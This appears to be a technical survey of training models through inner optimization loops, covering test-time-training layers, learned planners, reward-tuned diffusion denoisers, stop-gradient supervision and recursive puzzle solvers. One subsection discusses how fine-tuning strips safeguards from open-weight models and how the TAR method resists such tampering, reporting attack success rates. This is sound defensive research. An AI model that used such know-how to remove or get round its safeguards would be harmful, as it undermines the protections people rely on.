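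In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), the model takes several gradient steps on a set of reasoning traces before it answers a question. The inner objective is to predict the text of the traces. The outer loss measures whether the updated model gives the correct answer, so the two can conflict when a trace is wrong. Training could then favour starting weights from which learning to imitate wrong reasoning still leads to the right answer. The theorem allows this but doesn't establish whether it happens in these models.

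Updating on text that the model wrote itself creates a further problem, because the current weights produce the next stretch of text, which then changes the weights. Tandon's group tried this with 8,000 tokens of generated text. A separate language model predicted this text better than text from the full-attention model, and about 20 samples looked reasonable, though the group calls this evaluation limited. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies the same loop in TTT-E2E over long runs and reports that it destabilizes the model. The outer loss measures the updates on human-written text, so it doesn't directly train the starting weights to keep this loop stable.

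### Starting weights that resist fine-tuning

Developers can also deliberately choose starting weights that make later training fail. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and a few steps are often enough to remove the safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR to try to prevent this. TAR reverses the aim of MAML by looking for starting weights from which fine-tuning on harmful material does not work.

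TAR first applies an ordinary safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates fine-tuning runs of 64 steps and changes the starting weights to minimize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low if the model lacks the harmful ability after the simulated attack. The second keeps the model's predictions accurate on harmless text and its internal activations close to those of the safeguarded model. Backpropagating through 64 steps of a model with 8 billion parameters would take a great deal of compute, so the group used the first-order approximation, which treats the change that fine-tuning makes as a constant.

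The choice of L_TR was crucial. Using the negative of the attacker's loss, the obvious way to make the attacker do as badly as possible, led to starting weights that made the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps but let it recover afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being uncertain about the harmful material, and the resistance eventually extended across all 64 steps.

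They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, so a score near 25% means the safeguard has held. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best other method after fine-tuning | TAR before fine-tuning | TAR after fine-tuning | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
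|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Fine-tuning undid little of what TAR had achieved but most of what the other methods had. However, TAR caused a large drop in general knowledge, averaging 10.6 points. It was also less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model. The score for ordinary conversation also dropped, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

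These results show that the protection can last well beyond the 64 simulated steps. It also held against fine-tuning on data that was not used in TAR's training, but it weakened against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones. Tamirisa's group say that TAR is sensitive to which attacks are used in training, and report that they could patch particular weaknesses. They had also added some of the test attacks after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. The averages therefore fairly record what the final version withstood, but are less useful for predicting how it would hold up against attacks that nobody had thought of.

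TAR also assumes an attacker with a limited budget, since someone who could afford a large part of the original training could build an unprotected model instead. It makes restoring the ability more expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) continues this approach with larger simulated attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, which makes such methods hard to compare. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models.

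MAML's starting weights remained useful for 20 times as many steps as in training, and TAR's for about eight times as many. In few-shot learning, lowering the inner loss usually helps on new examples too, so extra steps are unlikely to undo what training achieved. But in TAR, every fine-tuning step works against the outer loss. The protection lasts only while the optimizer's path doesn't lead back to the ability, and a different optimizer takes a different path.

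The two small models from earlier in this section differ in the same way. When the label is 1 and the step size is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the model with weights s and w predicts 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two, and continues towards the right answer. Its starting weights still work with the new optimizer, only more slowly. The model with the switch was built to return −1, the opposite of its label, after one step of size 0.1. With the smaller step size, it returns −0.5 after one step and 7 after two.

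## Failure three: an inner objective that no longer means what it says

An inner objective is often named for what the optimizer is meant to reduce, such as recall error or the cost of a plan, but nothing in the outer loss keeps that name accurate. Training adjusts both the objective and every layer that uses the result, so the optimizer can keep lowering a "recall error" even when better recall no longer improves the answers.

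The clearest evidence comes from test-time-training layers. Such a layer projects each token to a key k, a value v and a query q. The inner step trains a small network f to predict v from k, and the layer outputs f(q). Researchers usually describe this as memorizing the key-value pair and then using the query to look it up. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this description in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* on three models: a language model with 760 million parameters, a model that draws a scene from a new viewpoint, and an image classifier. The first two use LaCT, a design that updates f after large blocks of tokens, and the classifier uses a related design called ViTTT.

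### Lower inner loss, worse predictions

Liu's group took trained LaCT models and increased only the number of inner steps at test time. The inner loss fell, as expected, but both the language model and the view-synthesis model got steadily worse.

LaCT's inner objective is the negative dot product

$$\ell=-\langle v,\ f(k)\rangle$$

This objective is the vector version of the straight-line energy. A larger output in the direction of v always scores better, so the objective has no minimum unless something else limits f. LaCT rescales its weights after each update, which keeps them bounded, but the objective itself still does not indicate when the value has been stored.

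Suppose f has a single weight W that starts at 0, the key and value are both 1, and the step size is 0.1. Without rescaling, W is 0.1 after one step and 1 after ten. The inner loss falls from −0.1 after one step to −1 after ten, but the later layers were trained on an output of 0.1 and now receive 1. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that extra steps produce a different computation from the one the rest of the network was trained with. The inner loss is therefore a poor measure of quality in these models, although the single step they were trained with might still store something useful.

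A developer who wants more steps can train with them. However, *GradMem* (2026), which writes a text into memory by gradient descent and trains through those steps, reports that each additional step can make training less stable.

### Why gradient ascent works after retraining

Liu's group then reversed the sign of every inner gradient, so that each step increased the inner loss. They retrained each model from scratch with the reversed steps instead of modifying a finished model, so all the other weights could adapt.

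| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | View drawing, signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent, retrained | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key used in place of the query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Only the last layer of f updated | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

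Ascent did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. The paper explains this with a theorem about any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias. Write the network as f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ computes features and W is the last layer. By the chain rule, one gradient step with step size η changes W to

$$W'=W+\hat v\,\phi(k)^\top,\qquad \hat v=-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(k)}$$

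The step also changes the earlier layers, and so turns φ into φ′. The output for the query is then

$$W'\phi'(q)=W\phi'(q)+\hat v\,\big(\phi(k)\cdot\phi'(q)\big)$$

The last term is a vector multiplied by the dot product of the key's features and the query's, which measures how well they match. Attention layers also add up vectors weighted by such matches. Standard attention passes the dot products through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, while *linear attention* uses them directly. After many tokens, the output contains one such term for each token, so the layer has the form of linear attention, and momentum changes only how much each term counts.

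For the dot-product objective, v̂ is ηv, and gradient ascent changes it to −ηv. The value v comes from a learned projection, θ_V. If training learns −θ_V instead, the two minus signs cancel and the layer computes exactly what it did before. The signs also cancel in the earlier layers of f, because every gradient of this objective is proportional to v. This holds as long as the values are not used elsewhere in the network.

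*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves a related symmetry that negates the last layer's starting weights and the layer that reads its output, instead of the values. Hu concludes that equal scores after retraining cannot show that the layer has no memory, because ascent with the opposite projection stores the same value that descent does. The symmetry guarantees that any solution available with descent is also available with ascent, but not that two separate training runs will find matching solutions.

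Relabelling is harmless when some fixed change to the learned weights would keep the outputs the same on every input and make the optimizer lower the objective as named. For LaCT's dot product, negating one projection does both. A reader who saw only the word "ascent", without checking the sign of the projection, would wrongly think the layer was forgetting its input.

The classifier's result is weaker evidence than it looks because, in the code that Hu inspected, the ascent option reverses the update of only one of the inner network's two parts. The other part, a small convolution, is still updated in the usual direction.

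The theorem also applies more narrowly than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues exclude methods such as TTT-E2E, whose inner objective is next-token prediction. That objective has no learned value projection whose sign could flip during training.

### When the sign matters

With a squared error instead of a dot product, flipping the projection is no longer enough. Take the single weight W again, with a key of 1 and a step size of 0.1. Descent and ascent give

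$$W\leftarrow 0.9\,W+0.1\,v\qquad\text{and}\qquad W\leftarrow 1.1\,W-0.1\,v$$

Changing the sign of v corrects the second term in the ascent rule but not the first, so each ascent step still enlarges what the weight held at the start, whereas each descent step shrinks it. The theorem still applies, because v̂ may depend on what W already contains, but the result is no longer plain linear attention. Researchers call the descent version the delta rule because it writes the difference between the value and the current prediction.

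Hu trained a small model using either gradient descent or gradient ascent on this objective in the inner loop. The model had to sort examples into eight classes after seeing 12 labelled ones. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 79.47% with descent and 70.38% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The outer training made ascent usable but did not fully close the gap with descent.

Hu also reversed the gradient in released language models without retraining them. The models use TTT-Linear, an older design whose inner objective is a squared error. Hu tested them on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, and the table gives their perplexities.

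| Change at test time | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed from the gradient | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No inner updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Running the optimizer backwards in a finished model was therefore far worse than not running it, so the direction of the inner step does matter to how a given model works. This doesn't contradict the retraining result, because here the other weights had no chance to adapt.

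The row with the prediction removed concerns a subtler gap between the name and the computation. TTT-Linear normalizes the inner network's output y before comparing it with a target u. At the initial settings, every normalized output has the same length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical stability. Expanding the squared error gives

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-u\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2-y\cdot u$$

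and the first two terms on the right cannot change when the weights of f do. What the code calls a squared error therefore starts out as a dot product with a normalized output. Training then learns a separate scale for each component of y, which brings back a part of the gradient that comes directly from the prediction. In the trained models, Hu found this part to be between 25% and 32% as large as the full gradient on average. Removing it raised perplexity by only about 3%.

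So these models depend heavily on their inner updates, but on this text they depend little on the explicit subtraction that distinguishes a squared error from a dot product. Hu cautions that the test used one book, which may have been in the training data, and that the remaining gradient still depends on the current weights through the normalization.

### Does the layer still store anything?

A layer that can be rewritten as linear attention can still have memory. If W starts at zero and two tokens have perpendicular keys of length 1, dot-product steps of size 1 produce W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ. Reading this with k₁ returns v₁ exactly. But such a layer does not revise stored values well. If k₁ later appears with a new value, reading with k₁ returns the sum of the old and new values, whereas a delta-rule step of size 1 would leave only the new one.

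The same reply applies to the experiment that used keys in place of queries. Liu's group argue that a real lookup would need a meaningful query. But reading with the current token's own key still retrieves whatever the layer stored under similar keys, which may be all these tasks require.

Their strongest evidence comes from removing features of the inner optimizer one after another, including the deeper network, the momentum and the learned step sizes, and retraining at each stage until only plain linear attention remained. That final model's perplexity was 0.37 higher than the original's and 0.87 higher than that of the best version, which updates only the last layer. In their implementation, the linear attention layer could also process text 29 times as fast as the original layer. At least on these measures, the more elaborate inner optimization brought little benefit.

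However, perplexity may be the wrong measure for a memory, because LaCT language models also have ordinary attention over recent tokens, which is enough for much of next-token prediction. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested whether models with half a billion parameters could find one specific item in texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

In the usual LaCT model, each gradient depends on what earlier updates have stored. A simplified version computes every gradient at the starting weights, as if nothing had been stored. The simplified version had a slightly lower training loss and found more items on average (37.9% against 28.3%), which seems to support Liu's group. But its whole lead in items found came from the easiest of three tests, where it found 90.9% against 44.9%. The usual model found more on the other two, with 28.1% against 15.8% and 11.8% against 7.0%.

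Li and colleagues suspected that two layers are hard to fit in one pass over a text, so they trained new models in which each layer had its own target and its own delta rule. Retrieval rose to 50.5%, still far below the 72.4% of full attention, and the training loss was lower than with either LaCT version. Over a long text, the inner updates cut the error in predicting values from keys by 82%, compared with 71% for a single-layer delta-rule model, although each model was measured on its own keys and values. Better inner fitting can therefore accompany better answers when the outer training uses the better optimizer from the start.

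*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from a nonlinear memory. Its models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, had lower perplexity and better recall than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which have linear memories. Some objectives also work better than others. *Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared inner losses in otherwise matched models. Squared error and the dot product performed about equally well, and none of the other losses tested was competitive.

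How much the inner problem matters also depends on how much of the network can adapt to it. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention layers of an image classifier that scored 72.05% with standard attention. With all the inherited weights frozen, plain linear attention scored 3.71% and the best test-time-training layer scored 67.33%. With everything fine-tuned, the scores were 63.30% and 69.25%. The test-time-training layer had some new weights to train in both cases, which linear attention lacked, but adding learned projections to linear attention raised its frozen score only to 24.39%. Fine-tuning the surrounding weights reduced the gap from about 64 points to about 6. A comparison between retrained models is therefore a poor measure of how much the inner objective contributes to either one.

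### Planners that do better with a wrong model

In planning, the named quantities are predictions about the world, such as where an action leads and what penalty it incurs. A planner trained end to end can learn wrong predictions that improve its decisions by offsetting a flaw in the planner itself.

Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017) observed this in *QMDP-Net*. Their network combines a learned model of a task with QMDP, a fixed planning algorithm for agents that cannot see everything about their situation. QMDP scores an action in each possible situation as if the agent could see perfectly from the next step on, then averages the scores, weighted by how likely each situation is. Planning this way takes little computation, but it assigns no value to gathering information, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway. In some of their simulated tasks, the network trained through QMDP did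 better than QMDP using the true model.

For example, a robot faces two doors and has no idea which is right. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the wrong one gives −10, and either ends the task. The robot can also look, which gives −1 and reveals the right door, or wait, which gives 0 and reveals nothing.

| Action | QMDP score, true model | QMDP score, learned model | Real result |
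|---|---|---|---|
| Open either door | 0 | 0 | 0 on average |
| Look | 9 | 9 | 9, if the robot then opens the right door |
| Wait | 10 | 8 | The robot still does not know |

With the true model, QMDP waits. Waiting gives it no new information, so it keeps waiting forever. Suppose training instead produces a model in which waiting has a penalty of 2. This penalty is false, but it makes QMDP look and then open the right door. The false penalty lowers the outer loss because it corrects for QMDP's false assumption.

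The same error causes harm in other situations. If the robot already knows the right door but someone is standing in front of it, opening it at once might earn 9, while waiting a moment would earn the full 10. The learned model scores waiting at 8, so the robot opens the door too early. A better planner using this model would make the same mistake.

This is useful compensation. A model's error qualifies if the same planner would make worse decisions with the true model, and if the error offsets an identifiable flaw in the planner. A planner without that flaw should then gain nothing from the error. Compensation differs from relabelling because renaming the quantities can't make the learned cost of waiting correct. Anyone who reads that number as a fact about the world will be misled, even while the robot performs well.

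A model can also be wrong in ways that don't affect the planner at all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that gives each situation a value, planners repeatedly compute

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

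where s is the current situation, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and γ discounts the future. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same result for every pair in the set.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a place worth 0 or a place worth 10. A model that predicts a single imaginary place worth 5 is value equivalent. But if the goal changes so that the second place is worth 20, the true average becomes 10, and the model still predicts 5 unless the imaginary place is also given a new value. The paper shows that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true model is left. A value-equivalent model's predictions are therefore reliable only for the policies and functions in that set.

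MuZero, the game-playing system that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a model of roughly this kind. It trains the model to predict rewards, values and promising moves along sequences of actions, but not to reconstruct the board or screen. Training does not differentiate through the tree search that uses the model, so MuZero is a related case rather than an example of unrolling. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that the learned model was poor at evaluating policies that differed from those in its training data, which limited how much further planning could improve the agent. MuZero's search reduces the problem because a learned policy steers it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, but a planner that searched more widely would lose that protection.

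### Denoisers trained for a reward

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start with random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, a network receives a noisy image and estimates the clean one, and a fixed sampler uses the estimate to compute a slightly less noisy image. Ordinary training adds noise to real images and penalizes the squared error of the estimate. The estimate that minimizes this error on average is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each one is.

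Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, added a second stage of training. They generated an image, scored it with a reward such as a learned measure of beauty, and sent the gradient back through the sampler to the network. To save computation, they could differentiate only the last few sampling steps, or just the last one. The sampler does not change, and the code still treats the network's output as an estimate of the clean image, but that output now also includes a shift that raises the reward.

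We can calculate the effect of this push if the network denoises single numbers instead of images. Suppose the clean numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has variance 1. The best estimate from a noisy number y is y/2. If the reward favours larger numbers, fine-tuning might change the output to y/2 + 1. The average squared error on the original data then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so the network has become a worse denoiser.

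However, y/2 + 1 is the best estimate for clean numbers with mean 2. If the system now generates such numbers, and its estimates at every other noise level are also right for them, the network is still a denoiser, but for a different collection of numbers. The change is then again a harmless relabelling.

Fine-tuning could also leave the estimates unchanged at high noise and add 1 only at the final step, where the noise has variance 0.01. The sampler would then return numbers that average about 1. The early estimates are right for a collection with mean 0, but the final estimate, y/1.01 + 1, would be right only for a collection with mean 101. No single collection makes both estimates right, and neither of these two collections matches what the system generates.

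An inner objective has lost its meaning when lower values no longer go with better answers to the same input, and neither a relabelling nor a known flaw in the optimizer explains why. The straight-line energy −3y meets this criterion because it keeps falling as y increases past the right answer. The corresponding criterion for a denoiser is that no single collection of images makes its estimates correct at all noise levels.

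A fine-tuned image model can lose its meaning in this sense and still produce the images its users want. Losing it matters to anyone who uses the estimates for another purpose, such as repairing a damaged photograph, or who runs the network with a different sampler. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the problem by fine-tuning towards a definite target, which is the original collection of images reweighted towards those with a high reward. The paper proves that reaching this target requires a particular noise schedule during fine-tuning, under which the finished image keeps no trace of the random noise it started from. A network that reached the target would again be a true denoiser, but for the reweighted collection.

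## Training each refinement step separately with stop-gradients

Training through the whole run rewards an early step for where the later steps end up. *Local supervision* instead trains each refinement step on its own target, with no credit for its effect on later steps. It takes little memory and can put the minimum of an energy exactly at the right answer, but only if the target is well chosen.

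### The procedure and the terms it removes

For an optimizer that takes K steps, one round of training works like this:

1. Take one step from the current candidate.
2. Compare the result with that step's target, and compute the gradient of this one step's loss with respect to the learned weights θ.
3. Put a stop-gradient on the result, so that the next step receives it as a constant.
4. Repeat from the new candidate until the run ends.

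The program can update the weights after every step or add up the gradients and update once.

Write L_j for the loss on the candidate y_j, and suppose the starting point is constant. If the program backpropagated through the whole run, the gradient would be

$$-\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=0}^{j-1}M_k^\top\Big[\prod_{i=k+1}^{j-1}(I-\alpha H_i)\Big]\nabla L_j(y_j)$$

where α is the step size, H and M are the Hessian and the mixed derivative as before, and earlier steps are on the left in the product. Each term gives the slope at y_k credit for its effect on the loss at step j. The stop-gradients remove every term in which another step lies between the two, and leave

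$$-\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{K}M_{j-1}^\top\nabla L_j(y_j)$$

With five steps, stop-gradients leave 5 of the 15 terms. The products that could explode or vanish are gone, and the program stores only one step at a time. As with first-order methods, it still has to compute M.

Stop-gradients also reduce computation. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) says that with a loss at each of T stages, full backpropagation takes on the order of T² computation, compared with T when using stop-gradients. The growth is quadratic when each loss has its own backward pass through all earlier stages, which is necessary if the weights change after each stage. With 16 stages, the backward passes would cover 136 stages in total instead of 16.

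With stop-gradients between steps, a learned starting point loses most of its training signal, because it receives gradients only from the first step's loss. Exarchos and colleagues argue that MAML and similar methods therefore generally need unrolling. They see no reason to backpropagate to a starting point that is only a guess the network did not produce.

### The target matters more than the detachment

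This example reuses the quadratic energy ½(y − b)², with five steps of size 0.1 from y = 0 and a correct answer of 1. After k steps the candidate is c_k·b, where c_k = 1 − 0.9^k. The five values of c_k are 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.3439 and 0.40951. They add up to 1.31441, and their squares add up to 0.40551.

Suppose the loss asks every candidate, including the first, to equal 1. With full gradients, the derivative of each candidate with respect to b is c_k, so training settles where

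$$\sum_k c_k\,(c_k b-1)=0,\qquad b=\frac{1.31441}{0.40551}=3.241$$

With stop-gradients, each step sees only its own direct effect, which is always 0.1:

$$\sum_k 0.1\,(c_k b-1)=0,\qquad b=\frac{5}{1.31441}=3.804$$

Both are further from 1 than 2.442, the result of training on the final step alone. The first step could reach 1 only if b were 10, so it pulls the shared minimum upwards. The pull is stronger with stop-gradients because they weight all five candidates equally, whereas full gradients give the early candidates less weight than the late ones.

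Now train the slope instead. At each candidate, the loss asks the slope y_k − b to equal y_k − 1:

$$\tfrac12\sum_k\big[(y_k-b)-(y_k-1)\big]^2=\tfrac52\,(1-b)^2$$

The candidates cancel, so b is exactly 1 regardless of how many steps the optimizer took, where it started, or whether the program used stop-gradients.

| What training asks for | Learned b | Answer after 5 steps | Answer after 50 steps |
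|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth candidate equals 1, full gradients | 2.442 | 1 | 2.429 |
| Every candidate equals 1, full gradients | 3.241 | 1.327 | 3.225 |
| Every candidate equals 1, stop-gradients | 3.804 | 1.558 | 3.784 |
| Slope equals y − 1 | 1 | 0.410 | 0.995 |

As before, the correct surface needs more steps or larger ones. On this bowl a single step of size 1 would be enough.

Requiring the right answer after a single step does less harm when the energy is more flexible. If training can also learn the curvature, it can arrive at the energy 5(y − 1)², which has its minimum in the right place and lets a single step of size 0.1 reach it from any starting point. But the curvature is now tuned to that step size. With steps of 0.2, an optimizer starting at 0 would jump between 0 and 2 forever, and with larger steps it would diverge.

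Stop-gradients are useful for slope training when the network cannot match the target slope everywhere. With full gradients, training could lower the loss by steering the run towards candidates where the slope is easy to match. Detaching the candidates removes the gradients that would steer the run this way.

### Training the slope in practice

Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, trained energies in this way for puzzles, matrix problems and path finding. Their method, IRED, replaced an earlier one called IREM, which unrolled the optimizer and which they describe as slow and unstable to train. IRED takes a right answer y\*, shrinks it slightly, adds random noise ε and trains the energy's gradient to equal the noise:

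$$\Big\lVert\nabla_y E_\theta\big(x,\ \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,y^*+\sigma\varepsilon\big)-\varepsilon\Big\rVert^2$$

A descent step then removes noise. If the only right answer is 1 and σ is 0.6, the noisy points are y = 0.8 + 0.6ε, and the best slope is (y − 0.8)/0.6. The minimum is at y = 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the answer, 1. Apart from the scaling, this is the slope target from the quadratic example. The program draws the noisy points directly instead of running the optimizer, so this loss has no optimizer run to detach.

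IRED learns ten such surfaces, from high noise to low. If an input has two equally good answers, 1 and −1, the best surface has a single minimum at 0 when σ² is above one half. Below that level it has two minima, which move towards the answers as the noise falls. At test time the optimizer starts from random noise, takes several steps on the smoothest surface, rescales the result and continues on the next one. It rejects any step that would raise the energy. The early surfaces therefore steer the optimizer according to a noise schedule that people chose, whereas unrolled training would have had to learn how to steer it.

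Correct slopes near the right answer do not guarantee that a distant valley isn't deeper. Du and colleagues therefore add a contrastive term

$$-\log\frac{e^{-E^+}}{e^{-E^+}+e^{-E^-}}$$

where E⁺ is the energy of the right answer and E⁻ that of a corrupted one, with the same noise added to both. Like LEO's rule, it compares energies directly and sends no gradient through the optimizer. On the matrix problems, the group made the wrong answers harder to reject by taking two gradient steps on the energy from each corrupted answer.

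Each table cell gives the score on problems like those in training, then the score on harder ones. The harder Sudoku puzzles have 17 to 34 given digits instead of 31 to 42, and the harder graphs have more nodes. The path score is how often the first move shortens the distance to the goal.

| Task | IREM (unrolled) | IRED without contrastive term | IRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% / 24.6% | 99.3% / 59.7% | 99.4% / 62.1% |
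| Which nodes are connected | 94.3% / 89.8% | not reported | 99.1% / 93.8% |
| Shortest path | 90.4% / 88.4% | 88.6% / 87.9% | 92.6% / 91.9% |

IREM learned one surface and IRED learned ten, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the unrolled gradient. Without the contrastive term, IRED did slightly worse than IREM on shortest paths. On the matrix problems, the two methods were close, with errors of 0.2063 and 0.2083 on the harder inversions.

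IRED's results with more steps are better evidence about its surfaces. On the harder matrix inversions, the error fell from 0.2110 with 10 steps to 0.2063 with 40, and accuracy on harder Sudoku puzzles also rose with more steps. An energy fitted to one step count, like the straight line −3y, would have given worse results with more steps. The surfaces still aren't right everywhere. IRED sometimes failed at Sudoku because an invalid board had a lower energy than the correct one.

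### Why denoising steps fit together

Diffusion models use nearly the same loss, and many separately trained steps produce a coherent result because the targets were designed to fit together. Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Looped Flows*, set this out for flow models, close relatives of diffusion models. A noisy point is a mixture x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ of random noise x₀ and the right answer x₁. If D is the denoiser's estimate of the clean answer, the sampler moves the point at the velocity

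$$\frac{D-x_t}{1-t}$$

Suppose the answer is always 1, so that D = 1, and the sampler starts at 0. It reaches 1 in five equal time steps, passing through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, or in two, passing through 0.5. Like the loss that put the quadratic's minimum at 3.804, this loss trains every step to give the right answer. But here D is only an estimate, and the sampler sets how far each step moves towards it, so no step before the last has to reach the answer.

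The loss at one noise level doesn't depend on what happened at the others, so training can draw the levels in any order. The drawback is that the network trains on noisy versions of correct answers and never on the sampler's own mistakes. Du's group argue that these mistakes accumulate in a diffusion model, and that taking several steps on each surface corrects them by bringing the candidate back to a minimum, where it is more likely to resemble the training points. On harder Sudoku puzzles, a plain diffusion model solved 10.3%. Without the contrastive term, their model solved 45.1% with one step per surface and 59.7% with several.

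### What detachment costs recursive models

Two small puzzle solvers from 2025 provide the clearest measurements of what is lost by cutting gradients. In both, a learned network computes each update directly, so there is no inner objective. The solvers can show how cutting gradients affects accuracy, but not where it places the minimum of an energy function.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) introduced HRM, a 27-million-parameter network with two modules that update their internal states at different rates. HRM works on a puzzle in up to 16 segments. After each segment, the training program measures the error of the current answer, updates the weights, and passes the internal state, detached from the gradient computation, to the next segment.

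HRM also cuts gradients inside each segment. In the experiments, a segment evaluates the modules six times, and the backward pass includes only the last two. Wang et al. justify this by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point, where another update would leave it unchanged. Implicit differentiation then applies, and they keep only the first term of its series. On the quadratic, that term is 0.1, and the whole series sums to 1.

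Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that HRM applies this approximation after only four evaluations, with no guarantee that the state has reached a fixed point. A plot in the HRM paper shows the state still changing noticeably even in a much longer run. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does not assume that a fixed point is reached. A single two-layer network updates a hidden state six times and then updates the answer once. It runs this cycle three times in each supervised step, and the backward pass covers all seven evaluations of the third cycle.

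On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with only 1,000 training examples, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. When the backward pass covered only the last two evaluations, TRM solved 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%. Covering the last four did not help. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried iterating to an actual fixed point, which would have justified the short gradient, but this slowed training and reduced accuracy.

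The six hidden-state updates have no targets of their own. If the backward pass leaves them out, they get no training signal for preparing a good answer, except through the weights they share with the updates it does cover. The 31-point loss therefore comes from cutting the gradient between steps that have no separate targets. TRM detaches each supervised step from the next in both versions, so that detachment does not explain the loss.

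In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the gradient cutoff more finely. They ran a two-layer network for eight loops and changed how many of the last loops carried a gradient. They scored single answers on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| Loops with gradient, out of 8 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.50% |
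| 2 | 34.25% |
| 3 | 36.88% |
| 4 | 38.75% |
| 5 | 39.50% |
| 6 | 39.13% |
| 7 | 37.75% |
| 8 | 36.25% |

Going from one loop to two added nearly 12 points, while the scores from three loops to eight are all between 36% and 40%. Gao's group attribute the decline at the end to unstable gradients, but a difference this small could also be due to chance. Their formula also sums the losses of all the loops that carry a gradient, so a longer backward pass also adds targets.

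Both results suggest that backpropagating through a few updates is worth the memory it uses when the updates have no targets of their own. Developers still train models this way. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a model that trains in 12 supervised segments. In each segment, it applies its shared block 21 times and backpropagates through the last seven applications.

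Repeating the supervised step also improves accuracy substantially. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that going from one segment to two raised HRM's accuracy by 13 points, and that eight segments doubled it. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size lowered accuracy by only about five points. Much of the gain from repetition came from using more segments in training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but run with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

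The ARC scores depend on more than refinement. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points to TRM's score. It also found that the model solved no puzzles when each puzzle's label was replaced with a blank or random one. Voting does not affect the Sudoku comparison, because HRM and TRM vote only on ARC.

The drawbacks of the stop-gradients between supervised steps are harder to determine, because none of these ablations removes them. One likely drawback is that the network learns fewer steps that only prepare for later ones. For example, a good first step in a Sudoku might be to note which digits could go in each cell without filling any in, but local supervision reinforces that step only if it immediately improves the answer.

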